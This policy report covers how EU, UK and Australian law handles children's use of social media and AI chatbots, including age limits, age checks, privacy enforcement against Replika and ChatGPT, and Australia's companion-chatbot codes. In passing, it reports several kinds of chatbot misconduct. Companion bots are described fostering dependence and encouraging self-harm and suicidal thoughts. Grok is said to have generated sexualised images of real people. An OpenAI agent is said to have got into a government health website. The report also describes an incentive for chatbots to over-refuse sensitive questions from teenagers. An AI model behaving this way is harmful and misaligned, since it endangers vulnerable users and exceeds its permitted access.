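
On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act to fill that gap. Article 14 would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, including the app in the example and ChatGPT. It would forbid features that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also stop a chatbot, by default, from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically for minors or encourage them to use it.

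The rule on dependency addresses harm that builds up over many messages, which content rules miss. But companies must predict when comfort will turn into reliance. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) notes that a bot can feel like a friend simply because its training made it warm and agreeable, and that Article 14 does not expressly deal with training.

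The rule on memory may also make chatbots miss warning signs, for example when a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night and the chatbot no longer has that conversation today. The safety exception is meant for this situation, but it works only if the company has kept the earlier conversation, which is the kind of sensitive record the rule is supposed to limit.

For social media and video-sharing services, the proposal also sets minimum ages:

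- Under 13, children could not have an account. A parent could still give them access to some video services made for young children.
- At 13 and 14, they could use only a restricted "mini account" that a parent sets up, with no more than an hour of screen time a day.
- From 15, they could open their own account, with the safety rules applying until they turn 18.

These age limits do not cover chatbots. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* called for a minimum age of 16 for both AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent. The two institutions will therefore have to negotiate whether a 14-year-old may use an AI companion at all, or only a safer one. Some countries have already acted, including France, which banned social media for under-15s in July 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan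 to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*.

Existing EU law sets no minimum age for social media or AI tools, but the Commission has already built an age-checking app. Users prove their age once, for example with an identity document, and the app then shares with websites only whether they are old enough. The app uses the same technical specifications as the digital identity wallets that member states are due to offer by the end of 2026. The Commission says it does not retain identity documents or biometric data (Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026)).

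The KIDS Act's protections would apply to every user unless the company had established that the person was over 18, so adults who wanted an AI companion with a memory would probably have to prove their age.

Existing authorities would enforce the KIDS Act, with the AI Act's supervisors overseeing chatbots, and fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. This would add to the workload of the small AI Office. The KIDS Act is not yet binding. Parliament and the member states must both approve it, and they could change any of these provisions.

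### Replika: privacy law as child protection

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, acted against Replika in February 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft and nobody had proposed a KIDS Act. It therefore used the GDPR and handled a child safety problem under data protection law.

Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but did not check their age or stop users who said in conversation that they were children. App store reviewers complained of sexual content. The Garante was also concerned that the app might attract emotionally fragile people because it offered to improve users' mood.

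The Garante's first legal argument was that Luka, the company behind Replika, had identified no valid legal basis for using children's data. Companies often rely on their contract with the user, because they need the data to provide the service. The Garante said that children cannot make a valid contract of this kind under Italian law, and Luka's privacy policy did not identify any other basis. The missing age check therefore undermined the lawfulness of the whole service for children, which gave the Garante grounds to act without proving that Replika had harmed anyone.

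The Garante then used an emergency power to order Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, the order effectively banned the product there. Data protection authorities in the other EU countries had the same power under the GDPR.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, 26 months after the block. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

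The Garante could act at once because it used an existing privacy law, but that law does not regulate the relationship between a chatbot and its users. Luka could meet every requirement in the decision with a proper legal basis, a clear privacy policy and a reliable age check, and Replika could still go on encouraging adults to depend on it. The remedy for children is to keep them out rather than to make the conversation safer. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would regulate the relationship itself.

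### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Eight weeks after the Replika order, the Garante used the same emergency power against ChatGPT. It acted after a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training its models on personal data, did not properly explain how it used the data, and did not check whether users were at least 13, the minimum age under its terms.

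OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after publishing clearer information, giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age. Children could still lie about their age, but a national authority had obtained changes from the leading AI company within a month, before any AI safety institute had been founded.

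In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign in Italy. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, so the ruling leaves largely open whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training ChatGPT on personal data.

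Italy would have less freedom to bring such a case now. In 2023 OpenAI had no European headquarters, so any national authority could act against it. In February 2024 it set up its European base in Ireland, and under the GDPR the Irish authority now leads on most cross-border complaints against it. A company can therefore influence which regulator supervises it by choosing where to put its European headquarters.

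### The digital omnibus and the AI Act

The Commission's digital omnibus of November 2025 is a package of bills, each amending several laws. It covers the AI Act, the GDPR, cookie rules and other data laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the Commission presented it as a way to cut the cost of complying with overlapping rules, with savings of €5 billion by 2029.

The changes to the AI Act are already law. They postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. They also ban, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual material depicting people without their consent. The Commission is investigating the social network X under the DSA over sexualised images from its chatbot, Grok.

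Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, complained that the original proposal did not protect children from "nudifying" systems, and asked lawmakers not to delay the existing timetable for any system likely to affect children. The final law added a ban on nudifying systems but kept the delay.

Postponing the rules for high-risk uses makes practical sense because companies cannot easily follow detailed rules before the technical standards and national authorities are ready. But it also rewards governments and companies that failed to prepare, and it delays safeguards for decisions about school admissions and exams. The duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers over them took effect on schedule.

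### The omnibus and the GDPR

The changes to privacy law are still a proposal. The Commission wants to amend the GDPR to state that a company may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of its "legitimate interest". This basis does not require consent, but the company must weigh its interest against people's rights, especially children's. People could still object. European privacy regulators had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could sometimes justify AI training, so the change would mostly give companies more certainty. It would also make it harder for an authority to argue, as the Garante did against OpenAI, that training had no adequate legal basis.

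The Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data. Data would not count as personal for a company that could not realistically identify the people in it, even if somebody else could. Other changes would reduce the number of data breaches companies must report and let them refuse people's requests to see their data when they judged the requests abusive.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They rejected the narrower definition but want to make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the governments, said the text would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). On the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org,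 Rudl argues that the governments' text makes data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of privacy (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

Critics also object because the Commission did not fully assess the plan's likely effects before preparing it. A European Trade Union Institute study, summarised by Turki (2026) on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' rights over their data. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their own data to defend their rights at work. A company might call such a request abusive because the driver wants the data for a labour dispute.

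In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon accepts that EU rules have become too complicated but finds that only a few of the Commission's proposed changes would simplify them. Berjon argues that a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims. This criticism is persuasive for access requests, where a company would have to judge people's motives instead of just handing over their data. It is weaker for incident reporting, where the Commission wants companies to file one report through a single portal instead of several to different authorities.

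In *How can the EU protect children online*, the digital rights network EDRi asks how the EU can promise children more safety while dismantling laws that already protect them. The KIDS Act would indeed add rules for chatbots while the omnibus would relax parts of the law that the Garante used against OpenAI. The GDPR's special protection for children would remain, however, including the requirement for parental consent when a company relies on consent to use a young child's data. Member states and Parliament have yet to negotiate the final text of the omnibus, so as of December 2026 the existing GDPR still applies in full.

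## The UK Online Safety Act, chatbots and children

Britain left the EU before the Digital Services Act passed and wrote its own law, the Online Safety Act 2023, for the same kinds of service. The British law is more specific than the EU's about age checks, but it doesn't cover many chatbots that talk to one person in private. In 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to extend the law to those chatbots and created new offences for AI tools that make sexual images. The government also plans to keep under-16s off social media from May 2027.

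### From risk assessment to fine

The Act covers user-to-user services and search services. The House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) lists dating apps and message boards as user-to-user services. A foreign company must comply if its service has links with the UK. Separate rules apply to sites that publish their own pornography.

Each provider must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. For "priority offences", such as terrorism and child sexual abuse, it must act without waiting for complaints.

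A provider must also assess whether children are likely to use its service. If they are, further duties have applied since July 2025. The provider must prevent children of any age from encountering pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It must also protect the age groups at risk from content involving bullying, hatred, violence or dangerous challenges. A service that allows the first kind of material must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it, but a service that bans the material and can remove it generally does not have to.

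Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) explains that a "highly effective" method has to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom lists seven methods that can qualify, including photo ID, credit card checks and software that estimates age from a face. Asking users to state their own age does not qualify. Because the software can misjudge someone's age by several years, Ofcom also recommends a "challenge age", as in shops that sell alcohol. For example, anyone who appears to be under 25 would have to prove their age in another way.

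Ofcom keeps updating its codes of practice, and in November 2026 it proposed tougher measures against child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Hash matching, an established tool, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. It works well against copies but misses newly generated images because their fingerprints are not yet on file.

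Ofcom can fine a large company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue for breaching these duties. It cannot resolve an individual family's complaint, but it can use complaints as evidence about a service.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 covered more than chatbots that users create for one another. According to *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gordons, the Act also applies if users can share a chatbot's output or talk to it together in a group chat.

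In December 2025 Ofcom added that the Act treats an AI-generated post on a social network the same as one written by a person. It also confirmed that the Act does not cover closed one-to-one chatbots such as the one in the opening example. The law firm CMS cites Replika, the companion app that Italy blocked, as a product that may fall outside the Act.

The Act covers chatbots that search the web, but imposes lighter duties on them than on social networks. Search services must minimise children's exposure to harmful material, though Ofcom notes that the Act does not require them to use highly effective age assurance. If the company in the opening example added web search to its app, it would have to consider the risk of self-harm content, but it could still accept a 14-year-old's false year of birth.

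The gap became a political problem in January 2026, when users made sexualised images of real people with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images spread. But the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) says Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

### A power to bring chatbots in

Ministers responded with their March amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Hanson and Levitt explained that regulations made under it could cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of an AI service to commit a priority offence, such as fraud.

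Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, thought this inadequate. In the Lords debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content. She added that a child entrapped by a chatbot has no one to turn to for help, because Ofcom does not handle individual complaints and the police do not regard a chatbot as a person they can pursue.

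On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The House of Commons rejected the proposal in April. Lord Hanson, for the government, told the Lords that ministers shared Kidron's aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it. The government offered a duty to report on progress by December 2026. A critic in the debate, quoted on Parallel Parliament, replied that the report would "protect absolutely no one today".

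The government had a reasonable case for preferring regulation. A chatbot's answers vary from one conversation to the next, and a regulator can require a company to keep testing and improving its chatbot, whereas a prosecutor has to prove that a particular offence has already happened. But the critics were right about the delay. The bill became law on 29 April, and DCMS did not open its consultation on using the power until 8 December.

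The consultation, which closes on 26 January 2027, also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom and are asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap in the law.

A separate category for chatbots would avoid treating them as a kind of social network, but it would also lengthen the Online Safety Act. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons already considers the Act too prescriptive. He expected chatbots to need tailored rules, which would make the Act more complex.

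### Offences for AI-made sexual images

Making an indecent image of a child has long been a crime in Britain, including a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph. For images of adults, the Online Safety Act made it an offence to share a sexual deepfake without the person's consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to create or request one without consent, and this has been in force since February 2026.

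These offences punish the people who make, request or share the images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also criminalises nudification tools, which produce fake nude images of real people, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It also contains an offence for AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images. Platforms will have to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report that it is non-consensual, and stop people from uploading it again. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that MPs backed criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove such images.

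Under the law on child abuse images, a company that tested whether its model could make them risked committing a crime if the model did so. The government therefore added clauses that let companies and responsible third parties carry out such tests. In a debate reproduced on Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* page, one peer complained that this was "permission, not obligation" and backed an amendment to make risk assessments compulsory and require companies to fix problems within 14 days. The clauses will help careful developers, but a company that would rather not know what its model can do has little reason to use them.

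### Age limits for social media and chatbots

The government announced a social media ban for under-16s on 15 June 2026, after a consultation in which nine in ten parents supported one. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gave ministers the necessary power, and they laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) says that from 26 May 2027 services will have to use highly effective age checks to keep out under-16s. DCMS expects the ban to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Facebook, X, Reddit, Discord and several others. Messaging apps and educational services will stay open to children.

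The ban will apply to a platform if its users can view content from other users and it also has either of these features:

- an infinite feed
- persuasive features, such as visible likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms, together with prominent ways to interact with other users

A closed chatbot does not meet the first condition because it shows nobody else's content. The ban therefore has the same gap as the Online Safety Act. From May, a 14-year-old could lose her Instagram account but keep her companion chatbot. Some children may spend more time with chatbots once social media is unavailable. In Ofcom research reported by the technology news site DIGIT, 11 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

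Ministers have promised separate rules for chatbots. They plan a minimum age of 18 for those that act as a "romantic companion" or have "similar intimate functionalities" (Pinsent Masons, *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed*). All chatbots would have to impose breaks on users under 18, and an expert panel would advise on their length and frequency (5Rights Foundation, *UK moves to tackle addictive features*). The government is also considering limits on chatbots that give mental health advice (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

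The age limit of 18 would be easy to apply to an app marketed as a virtual girlfriend. It would do less to protect teenagers who use a general-purpose chatbot as a confidant, which McStay found to be more common. Compulsory breaks would affect those users too, but they could interrupt a child in distress before the chatbot had told her where to get help. The panel will need to decide whether to allow exceptions.

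The table shows the status of the main measures on 8 December 2026. "Enacted" means Parliament has passed a provision, though it may need regulations or a start date before it takes effect.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Duties on illegal content | In force since March 2025 |
| Duties to children, including age assurance | In force since July 2025 |
| Offence of creating a sexual deepfake of an adult | In force since February 2026 |
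| Offences for nudification tools and AI generators of child abuse images | Enacted April 2026 |
| Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | Enacted April 2026 |
| Power to regulate closed chatbots | Enacted April 2026, regulations due in 2027 |
| Ban on social media for under-16s | Regulations before Parliament, due to start 26 May 2027 |
| Minimum age of 18 for romantic chatbots | Proposed |
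| Compulsory chatbot breaks for under-18s | Proposed |

### Age checks since July 2025

Age checks have spread quickly. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand data from 32 pornography, social media and dating services. The services completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. The sample is not representative, and the national total is probably higher.

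By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain checked ages, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 did neither. The number with checks had been falling since January because sites without checks were entering the top 100.

Sites that obey the law can lose visitors to sites that do not. Total visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after age checks began, but ten of the 17 sites without checks that Ofcom studied gained traffic. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. Search engines help people find these sites. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornographic terms in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors.

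Enforcement is meant to remove that advantage. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 per cent of those services had since added checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. The largest fine was £1.35 million, far below the legal maximum. Investigations appear to change most sites' behaviour, but there are thousands of sites and Ofcom has to pursue them a few at a time.

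People can also get round a check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. VPN use jumped when the checks began and then partly fell back. Ofcom's survey in March 2026 suggests children did not account for much of it. Only 5 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have admitted it. Ministers cited evidence of this kind when they decided in July not to ban VPNs or set a minimum age for them, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

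A survey by the charity Internet Matters, summarised in ESCB's *Online Safety Act Report 2026* (2026), found that children and parents widely regard age checks as easy to bypass. This is consistent with low VPN use, because children can also enter a false date of birth, borrow a parent's account or find a site that does not check.

### What children still see

The clearest benefit so far concerns pornography. Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 8 per cent visited a pornography site in a month. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and 87 per cent of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, probably because many children left when they met a check.

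Five children who visited pornography sites had also taken part in an earlier round of the study, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but the group is too small to support a general conclusion, and some had moved on to other sites. One 14-year-old boy who had previously visited only Pornhub went to 25 sites in the second round.

Social media has improved much less. The Christian charity CARE (2026) reports Ofcom's finding that 73 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds encountered harmful content in a four-week period, about the same as before the children's duties took effect. Children most often reported seeing it on TikTok (53 per cent), followed by YouTube (36 per cent). Exposure to the most harmful material fell on some services, but children reported more of some other kinds of harmful content.

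These figures do not prove that the duties have failed. Ofcom's tracking survey relies on what children remember, and its second round took place in November and December 2025, only a few months after the duties began. Exposure might have risen without the duties. But the results are poor for a law whose main purpose is to protect children, and Ofcom has identified a likely reason. Instead of checking everyone's age, some of the largest social networks use "age inference", software that guesses from a user's activity whether they are a child. Ofcom has long-standing doubts about this software and believes some services may have missed large numbers of children.

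Age inference could be even less reliable for a chatbot company if the child mostly asks about homework, because adults ask about similar subjects. The coming age limit of 16 is also difficult to apply in practice, because several of the usual methods show only that someone is over 18. A 16-year-old cannot, for example, use a credit card to prove that she is old enough for Instagram.

Nobody has comparable evidence for closed chatbots. Companies outside the Act do not have to assess the risks to children or answer Ofcom's demands for data, so the effect of new duties will be hard to measure without a survey before the duties start.

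### Free expression and privacy

*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a lawyer's blog post (Smith, 2026), reports that supporters of the Act find Ofcom slow and too cautious. Opponents say that the Act's scope is unclear, that it leads companies to remove too much lawful material, and that it discourages people from running small, low-risk forums.

The worry about over-removal comes from the penalties. A company that leaves up illegal material risks a large fine, while one that deletes a lawful post usually loses very little, so a cautious moderator will delete when in doubt. A chatbot company would have the same incentive to make its model refuse sensitive questions, such as a teenager asking how to help a suicidal friend.

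Ofcom responded to the complaint that it moves too slowly in evidence to the House of Lords, which Smith quotes. It said it must consult, base decisions on good evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond. These steps also protect free expression, so a faster regulator could make the other side's complaints worse. But the steps do not remove the burden on small forums. Some respondents told Ofcom that the cost of age checks had led services to leave the market or block British users.

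Privacy objections focus on age checks, since adults may have to submit a face scan or identity document to read or watch something lawful. Eight in ten people who had used online pornography told Ofcom they would be uncomfortable proving their age with a credit card. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults will not need a new check under the coming social media ban, for instance because they have held their account for more than 16 years or linked a credit card to it.

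Companies can limit the data they collect. Several pornography sites told Ofcom that their age-check provider sends them only a pass or fail. One said its provider keeps face images and identity documents for up to an hour, while a social media service reported storing data for up to 30 days. These are the companies' own accounts, but the ICO, the privacy regulator, has made a more independent assessment. On 8 December it published reviews of 14 age-check providers and concluded that checks need not threaten privacy (Smalley, 2026, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). This answers the claim that age checks are bound to be intrusive, but users still have no easy way to tell which providers are careful with their data.

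### The Children's Code and the 2025 data Act

Privacy law already applies to the chatbots that the Online Safety Act leaves out. The ICO's Children's Code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, whether or not users can contact one another. Under the code, companies should put children's interests first, use high privacy settings by default, and avoid designs that push children to give up more data. Breaching the code carries no penalty in itself, but the ICO must take the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken the UK GDPR.

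The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put part of this approach into the UK GDPR. A company designing a service that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect and support them. It must also take into account that children may understand the risks less well and have different needs at different ages. These duties and the Act's changes on automated decisions have been in force since February 2026.

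Those changes loosened the law on fully automated decisions. Previously, a company could let a computer make a decision that seriously affected someone, without human involvement, only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary or another law allowed it. A company can now use almost any legal basis, including its own legitimate interests. It must still tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and offer human review. The old limits still apply to sensitive data, which would probably include what a teenager tells a chatbot about self-harm.

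An age check that wrongly locks someone out could be a decision of this kind if the consequences were serious enough. The right to human review would then be important, because Ofcom found that many services had no appeals process for their age checks. Only six of the 32 services could say how many appeals they had upheld.

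## Australia: minimum age, chatbot codes and privacy reform

Australia already regulates the closed companion chatbots that Britain is still consulting on. It has also barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since 10 December 2025, so there is a year's evidence on a policy that Britain plans to adopt in May 2027. But when an OpenAI agent got into a government health website in June 2026, no Australian rule clearly required the company to report it.

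### The eSafety Commissioner's powers

Australia appointed an online safety regulator in 2015, eight years before Britain gave Ofcom that job. The eSafety Commissioner and her agency, eSafety, work mainly under the Online Safety Act 2021. Their main tools under the Act are removal notices, information notices and industry codes.

A removal notice orders a service or the person who posted the material to take it down, usually within 24 hours. It can cover the bullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal material. eSafety can therefore help individual victims, which Ofcom cannot do. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man who had posted deepfake pornography of several women to pay A$343,500, in a case eSafety brought. Removal notices do little, however, about a chatbot's private replies.

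An information notice requires a company to explain how it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. According to its website, eSafety can ask for one report or a series, and can publish summaries of the answers. The company must answer, but it can admit that it falls short of the expectations without facing a penalty, because they are not enforceable.

Industry codes are binding rules that trade associations draft and the commissioner registers if she thinks they protect people well enough. If she does not, she can write a standard herself, which gives companies a reason to offer something acceptable. The industry can still delay the process. The codes that now cover chatbots were due in December 2024, but eSafety extended the deadline several times at the industry's request. In April 2025 the commissioner told the industry that none of the drafts was good enough and gave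 it until 20 May to improve them. The last of these codes took effect in March 2026, 15 months after the original deadline for the drafts.

### What a companion chatbot must do

The commissioner registered six codes in September 2025. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* said many companion chatbots could hold sexually explicit conversations with children, and referred to allegations that they had encouraged suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. The codes also apply to app stores, games, social media and pornography sites. Three earlier codes covered search engines, internet providers and hosting companies, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

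The codes cover material that Australia's classification scheme for films and publications restricts to adults. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) lists pornography, high-impact violence, and instructions for self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The requirements focus on images and video but also apply to AI-generated material and companion chatbots.

In a statement from eSafety (2026), the commissioner said that providers of companion chatbots must either stop them from generating sexually explicit and other age-restricted content for anyone, or use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from it. Providers must also offer crisis and mental health information. If a company breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. If the company doesn't, it risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

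Under these rules, the app in the opening example would be breaking the law in Australia, even though the girl can talk only to the chatbot and the chatbot cannot search the web. The company would have to either stop the chatbot from giving her instructions for self-harm or find out that she was 14, and a false year of birth would be a weak defence.

The codes would do less about the preceding weeks, when the chatbot agreed that she was worthless, because such replies are not age-restricted material. The Digital Duty of Care Bill, which Parliament passed in November, is better suited to the problem since it covers chatbots that encourage dependence.

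One drawback of giving providers a choice is that a company that checks ages can leave its chatbot largely unchanged for adults, even though a 19-year-old in distress may need as much protection as a 17-year-old.

### Notices to four chatbot companies

On 16 October 2025, before the codes applied, eSafety sent information notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It asked each company how it had protected children between July and September that year (eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). A company that failed to answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*.

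eSafety published the results in March 2026. Many of the services did not check what their models produced for child sexual abuse material, or warn users that seeking it is a crime. Nomi and Chub AI said they had no dedicated safety staff or moderators at all.

These answers come from the companies themselves, but they are unflattering enough to be believable, and Ofcom has nothing comparable for closed chatbots. They describe the period before the codes took effect, so they show why Australia wanted rules but not whether the rules work. A second round of notices covering the months since March 2026 would be a fairer test.

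About two weeks after receiving its notice, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s worldwide. The company was also facing lawsuits from American families, which probably mattered more to it than the Australian notice.

### The minimum age of 16

The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 requires social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. It applies to services that let users post material and have social interaction as a significant purpose, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube and Reddit. Messaging apps, games, and services for health or education are exempt. Companies face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none.

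The Act bars children from having accounts but does not bar them from seeing content. A 14-year-old can still watch YouTube videos without logging in, but cannot post, comment or receive account-based recommendations.

The Act does not define "reasonable steps". In its guidance, eSafety expects a company to find and close under-16s' existing accounts, stop them from opening new ones, and let people challenge mistakes. Asking users for their age is not enough. eSafety suggests combining several methods, such as estimating age from a user's activity or face and asking for stronger proof in doubtful cases. A company may accept government identity documents but must also offer another method, and it must destroy the data collected for an age check after using it.

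A standalone chatbot is not a social media service under this law, because its users do not interact with one another. A child who loses her Snapchat account also loses its built-in chatbot, but she can keep ChatGPT or a companion app. The coming British ban has the same gap, but in Australia the codes at least partly fill it.

### Evidence from the first year

The government announced in January 2026 that companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. By December, Meta alone had removed more than 1.5 million, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia’s social media ban* (2026). The article adds that many under-16s are still believed to be using social media. Account totals are a poor measure of the law's success because one child may have several accounts and can open another after losing one.

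Researchers led by the University of Newcastle, in New South Wales, followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and compared their self-reported social media use before the law took effect with their use three months afterwards. The British Medical Journal published the study in June, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) summarises it.

More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts. About two thirds of the young people had met an age check, most often a request to state their age or supply a photo. Some had found ways round the checks:

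- 15 to 19 per cent used a fake account
- 9 to 29 per cent used somebody else's account
- up to 11 per cent used a private browsing mode

Daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds. It fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not restrict. This is slight evidence that the law works, because use among 14- and 15-year-olds might otherwise have risen too. But the groups are small and the data are self-reported.

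The main finding, that most children in the study were still on the platforms three months after the law began, is much firmer. Even if only 250 of the participants were under 16, chance would shift a figure of 85 per cent by no more than four or five points in either direction.

Weak checks seem to explain this more than children's skill at evading them. Asking users to state their age was among the most common checks, although this is not enough by itself under eSafety's guidance. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers, said the law's effectiveness would probably depend on how robustly and consistently companies' age checks are enforced. Britain intends to require "highly effective" checks, which is a stricter standard as worded.

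The ban does not seem to have driven children to chatbots, at least at first. In *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, Holt (2026) reports "no statistically significant change" in their use of AI chatbots, which is not surprising if most never left social media. Holt also reports that nearly 22 per cent of children were on Pinterest, which eSafety had decided was not covered by the minimum age.

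It is too early to judge the law's effect on children's wellbeing. The law has barely changed how much time children spend on social media, so it is unlikely to have done much for their sleep or mental health, and any improvement so far could easily have another cause. eSafety has commissioned a longer evaluation that will follow thousands of children for at least two years.

### Supporters, critics and the High Court

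Supporters argue that parents cannot solve this problem one family at a time. A 13-year-old misses her friends' conversations if she is the only one in her class without Instagram, but she loses much less if nobody in the class has it. This argument depends on most children leaving together, which has not happened. Supporters can reply that the law is aimed at children who are now eight or nine and have not yet opened an account. For this reason, experts cited in *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (Pandey, 2026) say people should judge the policy over years, not months.

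Critics say that the law cuts off isolated teenagers from people who support them, and that it may force everyone to prove their age. They also warn that it could make social media more dangerous for the children who stay. A child who opens a fake account as an adult loses the private settings and content filters that platforms give to teenagers. This is a serious objection, because up to a fifth of the young people in the Newcastle study were using fake accounts. Cornell (2026), in *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media*, writes that the early verdict from both headlines and children is that the ban isn't working.

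Two 15-year-olds, backed by the campaign group Digital Freedom Project, challenged the law in the High Court in November 2025. Reddit brought its own case the following month. Australia has no bill of rights, but its constitution implies a freedom of political communication, and a law that limits this freedom must have a legitimate purpose and be proportionate to that purpose. The challengers argue that teenagers take part in politics online and will soon be voters. The evidence on evasion could help them, since a restriction that achieves little is harder to justify as proportionate. The law was still in force a year after it took effect.

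### Privacy reform: what passed and what waited

Australia's Privacy Act dates from 1988. After a long review, the government agreed in 2023, at least in principle, to modernise it broadly, but the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 made only some of the changes.

Since June 2025 people have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy. They must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless, so the new right is of limited use against a company whose AI system did something nobody expected. The Act also made it a crime to publish someone's personal details to menace or harass them.

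From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose when they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people. According to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, the duty also applies when a person makes the final decision but the program is a key factor. Organisations must put this information in their privacy policies, which few people read. British law also requires companies to offer human review.

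The most important change for chatbots is the Children's Online Privacy Code, which the privacy regulator must have in place by the same date. It will cover social media and many other online services that children are likely to use, so a closed chatbot should fall within it. The British Children's Code was a model for it, but breaching the Australian code will itself breach the Privacy Act.

The government put off several larger reforms, including a right to have data erased and a requirement that any use of personal data be fair and reasonable, whatever the user had agreed to. It also kept the exemption for most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. That exemption could be a problem for the new children's code, because a very small company can make a companion app. *Privacy Law Annual Update 2025* (2025), by the Australian law firm Mallesons, called 2025 a year of "fitful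 progress" on reform.

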